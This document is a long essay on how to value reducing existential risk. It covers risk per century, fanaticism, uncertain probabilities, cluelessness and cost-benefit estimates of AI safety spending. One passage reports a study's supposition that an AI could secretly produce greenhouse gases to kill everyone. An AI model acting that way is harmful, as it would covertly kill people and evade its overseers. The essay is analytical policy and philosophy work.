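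Bostrom estimates that lowering existential risk by 1 in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad uses this estimate as an example of confusing total risk with the risk per century. It holds only if the total risk over the next ten million centuries falls by that amount. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average less than about 2 in a million, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than pessimists think it is now. If a project instead lowers only this century's risk by 1 in 100 million, and the risk is 20% in every century, the project is worth 50 lives under the constant-risk model, assuming Bostrom's population of a billion.

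To show the effect of ignoring other risks, Thorstad uses a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that without such an extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth for the next million years. But preventing a pandemic does not save all those people if something else is likely to kill them. The table uses one of the study's three estimates of biological risk, which is a range of 0.005% to 0.014% a century.

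| Calculation | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, with biological risk cut in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, with biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% a century, with biological risk cut in this century only | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity is cheaper than that on the original estimate, but far more expensive after either correction at a 20% risk. Some governments would still consider it good value, because they accept costs of tens of thousands of dollars per year of life. The corrections assume that the other risks never fall. If those risks faded after a century or two, preventing a pandemic now would save many more lives.

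His point about population applies even if the time of perils is real. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people living on Earth in each century for another 500 million years, or 50 million billion future lives. But women now have an average of about 2.3 children, and the figure is falling. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That would lower MacAskill's total by a factor of around two million. Groups with large families might reverse the decline, but birth rates are falling in those groups too, and children often don't copy their parents' family size.

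It is a mistake to treat the largest possible population as the expected one. But we can't be certain that birth rates will be low, since nobody can know how many children people will want in a thousand years.

Thorstad also tests a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney finds that $1 million does more good spent on preventing extinction than on global health if the later risk is below 1.34% a century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers spend a thousand years filling each star system before moving to the next, five light-years away. For this to hold, the later risk then has to be below about 0.145% a century.

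The corrections weaken the case for AI safety less than the case for biosecurity. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate was that $100 of AI safety work saves 100 lives, assuming 10^14 people are still to come. If the risk is 20% in every century and ten billion people live in each, the same method gives 0.05 lives, which is 2,000 times lower but still twice the figure for bednets. This result still relies on their guess about how much the money reduces the risk, so it is weak evidence that AI safety is the better choice. But it shows that AI safety could remain a top priority at the margin even if the future population is not astronomically large.

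### How likely a safe future has to be

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. In the example with a 20% risk this century and 0.01% afterwards, removing this century's risk adds 2,000v. Someone who gives that future a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should still value removing this century's risk at about 21v. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar reply using a possible future population of 10^52, and disputes Thorstad's corrections in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025).

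Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He thinks a strong, initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before anyone gives it more than a trivial probability.

He is right that 1% is not a neutral starting point. But in this example the safe future adds more than v unless someone gives it less than a 1 in 2,000 chance, and a probability that low also needs an argument. For most of its history humanity faced only natural risks, which one study cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner puts below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Humanity has therefore lived with a risk that low before, though no civilisation with our technology has. The much larger multiples depend on even safer futures. If the later risk were one in a million per century, a 1% chance of that future would make removing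 this century's risk worth about 2,000v, and nearly all of that value would come from a possibility the person considers 99% likely to be false.

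## Acting on small and uncertain probabilities

People object to acting on a small chance of a safe and enormous future for different reasons, and an argument that answers one objection can still fail another. Some think very small probabilities should not settle a decision. Others say nobody has any basis for the probabilities, whether small or large. Still others doubt that we can tell whether our efforts will do good or harm.

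### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom illustrated the problem with tiny probabilities in a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward tomorrow. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10^16 chance that the mugger will deliver, an offer of 10^18 days of happy life is worth 100 days in expectation, more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer. A person who always maximised expected value would seem to have to hand over their wallet to anyone who promised a large enough reward.

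Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can outweigh any certain, moderate good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000, who could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a slim chance of one day allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value. Harris writes that Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most serious objections to strong longtermism.

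It is surprisingly hard to avoid letting tiny probabilities of enormous rewards guide decisions. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years at 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks well worth taking, because it multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

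Any theory about such choices has to do one of three things:

- Recommend the whole series of trades. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Allow the person to refuse some trade, however much larger the next reward is. They call this timidity.
- Deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

They concentrate on the first two and find drawbacks in both. A natural way to be timid is to say that there is a limit to how good a life can be. Suppose 10^10 happy years would take someone very close to that limit, and they must choose between two coin tosses. The first pays 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid person has to prefer the first, because the extra years add almost nothing.

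Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for sure, which brings back Pascal's original argument for believing in God. They would also want to swap any prize they won in the St Petersburg gamble for another go. The gamble has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but every prize is finite.

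### Wilkinson's defence, and ignoring small chances

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. He doesn't trust the intuition against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This is a good reason to doubt our intuitions about a probability of 1 in 10^100, though it doesn't show what we should think instead.

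His main arguments concern what we would have to believe if we rejected fanaticism. One is that our choices would depend on distant events we can't affect, such as how life went in ancient Egypt. As an invented example, suppose value has a ceiling, so that N good lives are worth N/(N + 1 million), which never reaches 1. We can either add one good life for certain or take a 1 in a million chance of adding ten million.

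- If nobody else has ever lived, the certain option adds about 0.0000010 and the gamble about 0.0000009, so we should choose certainty.
- If ten million people have already lived good lives, the certain option adds about 0.000000008 and the gamble about 0.00000004, so we should gamble.

We would need to ask an Egyptologist before deciding whom to help. This seems absurd, and Wilkinson defends the argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Still, a person might reasonably accept some absurd results about ancient Egypt rather than hand over the wallet.

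The simplest way to keep the wallet is to ignore very small chances, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But a 1/2 chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different decades, each with a minuscule probability, and we can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate a version they call tail discounting, which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties.

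If Pascal ignores probabilities below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, he can dismiss the mugger. But a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough reward, which is almost as unlikely, would still be better than any certain good. And a chance of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one, if the first fell just below the threshold and the second just above it. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse the proposal, and it is hard to see how any particular threshold could be justified.

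### Total risk and one person's share

A 10% chance that AI kills everyone is too high to be Pascalian. People insure their houses against much less likely disasters. The probabilities become tiny only when we consider how much one person can reduce the risk.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of an institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. His *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) argues that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone is well above any threshold people seriously propose for ignoring small probabilities. But if 1,000 mathematicians contribute equally, each has only a 1 in a million chance of making the difference. If the same reduction costs $1 billion, someone who gives $1,000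 has a 1 in a billion chance.

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, each mathematician would ignore the chance and stay at home, and together they would give up a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving eight billion people. So it seems wrong to apply the threshold to each person separately. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, whose paper Harris summarises, argues that discounting small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugger without undermining longtermism.

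Voting is the usual comparison. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would bring each of 300 million citizens a benefit worth $100. The expected value of the vote to the country is $500, and few people would call the voter a fanatic for casting it. On the figures above, a donation of about $17,000 would have the same chance of preventing extinction.

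The comparison with voting works for individuals, but it assumes that the group as a whole makes a difference. Voters together are certain to decide the election, whereas AI safety researchers together might change nothing. We can use past elections to estimate the chance of a close one, but we have no record of past extinctions from which to estimate the researchers' chances.

This suggests testing whether an effort would have a substantial chance of success if many more people joined in. Voting passes this test, and AI safety work plausibly does. Paying the mugger fails it, because even if a million people handed over their wallets, success would still depend on his being able to do what he says, which is nearly impossible. Treaties, regulation and large research programmes can pass, and so can a small gift to one of them. Positronium research can't, and neither can a project whose only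 appeal is a minute chance of affecting 10^54 lives.

### Probabilities without a basis

The test relies on having some idea of the probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where we don't. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) applies the distinction to AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way because there are no earlier cases to count. Gunitsky doesn't mind people giving a percentage as long as everyone understands that it expresses personal confidence. He objects to treating it like lottery odds, which makes it look far more precise than it is.

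He also doubts that disaster has one fixed probability. He compares alignment to civilian control of an army, which a state has to maintain for as long as it has an army. On this view, the chance of disaster depends on what people keep doing, and a single technical success would not keep it close to zero permanently.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, consider where estimates of these probabilities could come from. Past frequencies don't help, since we can't learn much about losing control of a superintelligent machine from the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. A reliable theory can replace past cases, as physics partly does for asteroids, but AI has no such theory, which leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs more than that to restrict people's freedom,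 for instance by banning the open release of AI models, because it owes the public an explanation they can examine. This is a strong objection to using the estimates to justify coercion, but a weaker one to using them to decide where to donate.

A *Breakthrough Journal* essay of November 2026 takes the complaint further by asking how a disaster would actually happen. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gases to kill everyone. The essay asks why an AI that could take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. It recommends paying more attention to catastrophes that people would survive, whose causes are more familiar.

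The estimates range from under 1% to over 30%, for outcomes that are not quite the same. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), concludes that we can't learn much about the world from the predictions. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that even Hinton, who has called 10% "not unreasonable", adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Forecasters normally earn trust by setting a deadline and waiting to see who was right, which is little use for extinction. Harford describes a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives. We can observe such events, and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

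### Whether anyone can refuse to give a number

A common reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 100 units of damage, and a safety programme that costs 2 units would halve its probability. The programme is worth funding if the risk is above 4%. A government that rejects it because nobody knows the odds makes the same choice as one that is confident the risk is below 4%.

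The reply is right that doing nothing is also a choice, but this shows less than people sometimes claim. The refusal is consistent with any probability from 0 to 4%, and the government may have refused for another reason, perhaps because it doubts that the programme would work. Having to choose also doesn't make an estimate well founded. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a subjective probability only has to be consistent with the person's other beliefs, so someone who says 1% and someone who says 90% can both meet the requirement.

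Another option is to state how much is unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die on which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, and it could be as high as 4/6 if all the hidden sides have stars. Lohn calls the lower bound belief and the upper bound plausibility. A single estimate of one half would hide the fact that we haven't seen half of the die.

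Someone with a range of probabilities still has to decide what to do. Many people are ambiguity averse, meaning they prefer known odds to unknown ones. One strict version of this attitude is to judge each option by its worst expected result in the range. Suppose the risk in the example could be anything from 1% to 20%.

| | Expected loss if the risk is 1% | Expected loss if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
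| No programme | 1 | 20 |
| Programme | 2.5 | 12 |

The worst result is 20 without the programme and 12 with it, so an ambiguity-averse government would buy it. But ambiguity about the programme's effect can reverse that choice. If the programme might backfire and raise a 20% risk to 30%, its worst result becomes 32, and the same government would refuse it. A donor who dislikes unknown odds might likewise prefer bednets to AI safety research, because only bednets have a measured effect.

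The precautionary principle has a similar weakness. Under its moderate form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying affordable protection against serious or irreversible harm. This is sensible and supports cheap safety measures now. A stronger form would forbid a technology until its makers prove it safe. That gives little guidance when allowing and forbidding the technology might both be disastrous, for example if one country stopped developing AI and a more reckless rival continued.

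Precaution also doesn't determine how much to spend. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once human extinction enters a calculation, almost any cost seems tolerable. Its example is the fear among scientists in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't, and tested the bomb three years later. This is an attractive model, but it depended on physics that could settle the question. With AI, the investigation may have to go on for years while companies build the systems.

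This objection is weakest against measures that make sense at both ends of the range. Reporting AI accidents, testing new models and securing them against theft cost relatively little and would be useful even if extinction were very unlikely. They also produce evidence that could narrow the range. Spending a wartime share of the economy is much harder to justify this way, because it might be a bargain if the risk of extinction is 20% but a terrible waste if it is 0.1%.

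### Effects that fade with time

Even with a well-founded estimate of today's risk, we would need to know how long the benefits of reducing it would last. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) considers the objection that the far future may be so hard to predict that near-term effects should decide what we do. Societies may be chaotic, so that tiny differences we can't measure greatly change what happens later. The paper adds that it is hard to find anyone who has successfully predicted events even centuries ahead.

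Tarsney supposes that an action makes the world slightly more likely to enter some lasting good state, such as one in which humanity survives. Later events can cancel the difference. Humanity might die out anyway from another cause, or, if it had died out now, another intelligent species might have evolved to replace it. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the value of the action is

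p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the change in probability that the action produces and v(t) is how much better the good state is in year t. If r is 1% a year, only 1 part in 22,000 of the expected effect remains after a thousand years.

The result depends on v(t). If humanity stays on Earth and v is constant, the integral is v/r, so a rate ten times lower makes the action worth ten times as much. If humanity spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of time. The integral is then proportional to 1/r⁴ (ignoring the wait before settlement begins), and a rate ten times lower makes the action worth 10,000 times as much.

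Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, because even a small chance of a very low r and a vast civilisation adds so much expected value. But Tarsney also finds that, on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities. Gowers's mathematicians, for example, might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. If nearly all the value lies in a future where humanity settles the stars (say a 1% chance) and r is very low (say another 1%), their chance of securing that value is 1 in 10 million. Their effort was nowhere near Pascalian when we counted only eight billion lives, but it is much closer when we include the value of a civilisation that spans the galaxy.

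Because extinction is permanent, preventing it still does better under this objection than a tax reform or a new school curriculum.

### Cluelessness

In Tarsney's model, we know that an action helps, but not for how long. Cluelessness is worse because we can't say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling kind. If you delay a stranger in traffic, you may change when he conceives a child, and so who is born. The child might become a tyrant or a great doctor, but you have no more reason to expect one than the other, so you can ignore both possibilities. In the troubling kind, you have real reasons to expect good effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, and they don't cancel out.

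AI safety work can be like this. Suppose a researcher finds a better way to make AI systems follow instructions. By itself, the method would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 in 10,000. But it also makes the systems more useful, which attracts investment and brings powerful AI closer, leaving less time for other safety work. Suppose the researcher thinks this raises the risk by somewhere between 1 and 5 in 10,000. Publishing the method might then lower the total risk by 1 in 10,000 or raise it by 3 in 10,000. (The figures are invented, but the worry is a common one.)

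Economic growth raises a similar difficulty. It might shorten the dangerous period, but Greaves and Tarsney point out that it could also bring general AI sooner, which would increase the risk if the governments and companies in charge would have better values at a later date.

The researcher could pick a single figure, such as the middle of the range, and act on it. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen considers people who think their evidence doesn't justify any single figure. He discusses a rule that rejects an option only if some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Publishing is better on some sets and keeping the method secret is better on others, so the rule allows the researcher to do either. The rule is just as permissive about most charities, including bednets, since saving lives also changes population, politics and growth in ways nobody can trace.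 Cluelessness is therefore a poor argument for choosing bednets over AI safety, because it casts doubt on nearly every claim about which cause does the most good in the long run.

Some work seems less likely to backfire than the researcher's method. Securing a laboratory against theft is unlikely to make its AI systems more capable, and improving ventilation to protect against pandemics has few obvious ways to backfire. Gathering information can also help, unless the research is dangerous or the delay is harmful. None of this removes cluelessness entirely, because stolen AI systems and pandemics also affect history in ways that nobody can predict.

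Someone might respond by ignoring the distant effects they can't assess and judging an action by what it will do over the next few decades. This may not be justified, since the distant effects may be far larger. But most people make decisions this way, and an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive today.

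## The case that counts only people alive today

Governments already pay to prevent deaths among their citizens, and many use a standard method to decide how much to spend. Some economists and philosophers apply this method to existential risk and give no weight to people who don't exist yet, so they don't have to settle how large the future is or whether we can influence it. The amount worth spending then depends on how likely a catastrophe is to kill people now alive, how much those people would pay to avoid it, and how much the spending would reduce the risk.

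### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay to remove a small risk of death, and isn't the price of any particular person's life.

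Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe how much people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

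These figures compare safety with the other things Americans buy, not with other ways to save lives. A programme that saves lives for $5 million each easily passes the American test, yet bednets save over a thousand times as many lives per dollar. So cost-benefit analysis can show that a government spends too little on reducing a danger without showing that the danger should be anyone's top priority.

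### What a one per cent risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000. The sum is large because it reflects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger lies sometime in the next two decades, people could spread the cost over 20 years and pay roughly 5% of GDP a year.

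That is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. If $1 million would remove it, nobody should spend more, and if no amount would help, nobody should spend anything.

Jones considers 1% a reasonable benchmark for the existential risk from AI. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who distrusts such estimates can use a lower one. At a risk of 0.1%, people should pay at most about 0.5% of GDP a year over 20 years.

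Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. He admits the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was relatively short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two co-authors had calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%. People could also see the deaths, and they knew that staying at home would prevent some of them. The comparison is good evidence that a rich country can bear a cost of this size, but weak evidence that it should do so for AI.

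### How much safety the money buys

To get from willingness to pay to a budget, Jones needs to know how far spending lowers the risk. He begins with a short formula:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of income that goes to safety.
- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the risk.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, divided by their consumption.

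The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so s is about 1.8% of GDP.

His full model adds diminishing returns. People spend a constant share of income on reducing the risk for some years, and then the danger either kills everyone or passes. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the danger comes after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of the risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

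| Assumption | Best spending each year (% of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |

Jones then runs the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Either changing the baseline risk to 0.1% or making the spending five times less effective would be enough to bring the best amount to zero.

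These detailed figures come from the March 2025 working paper. Jones has since published the work as a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and repeats in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases considered.

The model's results are hard to reconcile with the working paper's simpler arithmetic. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk in the baseline is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so nobody who valued their life at $10 million would agree to it.

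The model appears to count ten years of spending as if it were one. In the short formula, V is 180 if people pay for a single year. If they pay for ten, the value of their lives has to be divided by ten years of consumption, which lowers V to 18 and the best level of spending from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.2%. In the full model, the same correction means the first dollar spent buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

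This weakens the case for safety spending less than it seems to, because the baseline assumes that the first dollars achieve very little. Under that baseline, $100 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 80,000. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would lower it by 1 in 100,000. If they are right, each of the first billions spent would be worth about $33 billion to Americans alone. The result therefore depends far more on the assumed effectiveness of spending than on the value of a life, which economists know to within a factor of two or three. Whether more money would actually reduce the risk is a separate dispute that Jones's method cannot settle.

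### A planner who can buy complete safety

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner for all of humanity. In their scenario, an AI system can do every job better than people and takes over the important decisions. If its goals are right and stay right, the economy grows by 30% a year in their central case, compared with the 1.75% they expect without such a takeover. If the goals are wrong, everyone dies at once. If the goals start out right but the system can't correct them when circumstances change, everyone dies later.

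They ask what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year forever, to make the good outcome certain. If there is a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10% at every combination of growth and discount rates they consider. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 25%. It is 87.5% for removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

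This is much more than Jones's rough figure of 5% of GDP a year for 20 years, partly because the planner removes two risks instead of one. Growiec and Prettner also count an endless future in which people become enormously rich, whereas Jones counts the remaining life of an average American at today's standard of living. That future includes people not yet born, so their calculation isn't strictly about the living, although the discount rate keeps distant generations from dominating it. Growiec and Prettner also value life more highly. By their numbers, a year of life today is worth about 11 years of consumption, compared with between four and five for Jones.

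The planner is also paying for a guaranteed reduction in risk, which nobody can buy in reality. The result puts a monetary value on avoiding the risk, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on research that might fail. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety on a "colossal" scale. That is plausible given how little the world spends, but the conclusion depends on what extra money would achieve, which they don't estimate.

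The same model gives a less robust answer to their other question, how much extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on h, the number in the Ramsey rule that measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If h is 1, the planner would accept an immediate risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% if h is 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% if h is 2. At the higher values, people soon have nearly everything that money can give them, so no amount of growth is worth a serious chance of death.

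The 0.28% also depends on the level of consumption at which life stops being better than death. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would fit an income of $47,000 a year and a threshold of $1 a year. With a threshold of $500 a year, the same equations give a limit of about 6%. The planner's willingness to pay for safety changes much less, from 25% of consumption to 19%. So the model gives fairly solid support to the claim that people should pay a lot to avoid a 1% risk, but little support to any precise limit on the risk they should accept.

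### A programme for the United States

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of things a government could buy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since at least five-ninths of the world's population would die, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

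Their programme includes vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate its value as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
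2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, a discount rate of 7% reduces this to $646 billion.

The programme passes the test even under deliberately unfavourable assumptions. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and the benefits to them alone, worth $517 billion, exceed the cost. The total benefits are over 20 times the cost if we use the official central value of life, a 3% discount rate and the cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, 0.5 percentage points.

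They base the 0.1 points on a thought experiment rather than on evidence about each project. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ in the ways we are uncertain about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar", and it probably is for the programme as a whole, which would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in only 1 world in 1,600.

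The case is much stronger for pandemics than for AI. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so it would be worth paying up to $32 billion a year to lower the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Their pandemic measures cost less than that, and would be justified even if no pandemic could kill 5 billion people. AI safety and governance have no comparable record. But they make up at most $10 billion of the programme, which on the cautious assumptions above would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

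The best-documented cost-benefit case for acting on existential risk is mostly a case for biosecurity. It supports spending about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14% of American GDP, of which AI would receive up to $1 billion. For AI, $1 billion would still be a very large increase. Shulman and Thornley put the world's spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, though they were writing before the most recent growth in the field. Other countries would benefit as well, and Shulman and Thornley note that a coalition could afford measures too expensive for any one member. A project that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the cost-benefit test for the United States alone, but could pass it if other governments shared the cost.

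### Whether longtermism asks for too much

Shulman and Thornley believe that governments cannot use the argument from the size of the future, because it sets no limit on what the present generation must give up. A government that followed it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from any technology that could be dangerous, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove such a government from office, because it would pay for these measures by raising taxes and cutting pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts.

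They also argue that little would be lost by adopting only the measures that pass a cost-benefit test, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and better monitoring might halve the second. Either one alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

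This works well for measures that block the same danger at different stages. It is less convincing if some dangers need a very large effort before anything works. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could also justify heavy spending if the risk were high and money reduced it effectively, as Growiec and Prettner's figures show, but voters would then be paying for their own survival.

A policy that counts only living people would neglect refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

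Ord replies that longtermism need not demand too much sacrifice, because longtermists can also accept a limit on it, or value survival for reasons that don't depend on the number of future people. In his book *The Precipice*, he suggested that the world should first increase its spending on reducing existential risk at least a hundredfold, until it exceeds spending on ice cream. He thought 1% of world output might be a good target in the longer term.

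Thornley accepts that some longtermist arguments don't imply excessive spending, but he doubts that they can guide a budget. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, they don't show how much a project must lower the risk, per billion dollars, to deserve funding. He also calls Ord's 1% a good target, although 1% of American GDP is about seven times what the American programme would cost in an average year. Ord's figure is a sensible ambition for a neglected field, but neither he nor Thornley shows that the last dollar would be well spent.

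### What people lose if AI comes later

All these calculations treat AI as a danger that we spend money to avoid. But people alive today might also gain a great deal from AI, and they would lose some of those gains if safety measures delayed it. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what one-off risk of killing everyone we should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He concluded that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Ten times the income adds only a little to a comfortable life, but another 40 healthy years might be worth as much as the first 40.

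Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live for about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

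(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI extended life by only 20 years, to 60, the limit would be 33%.

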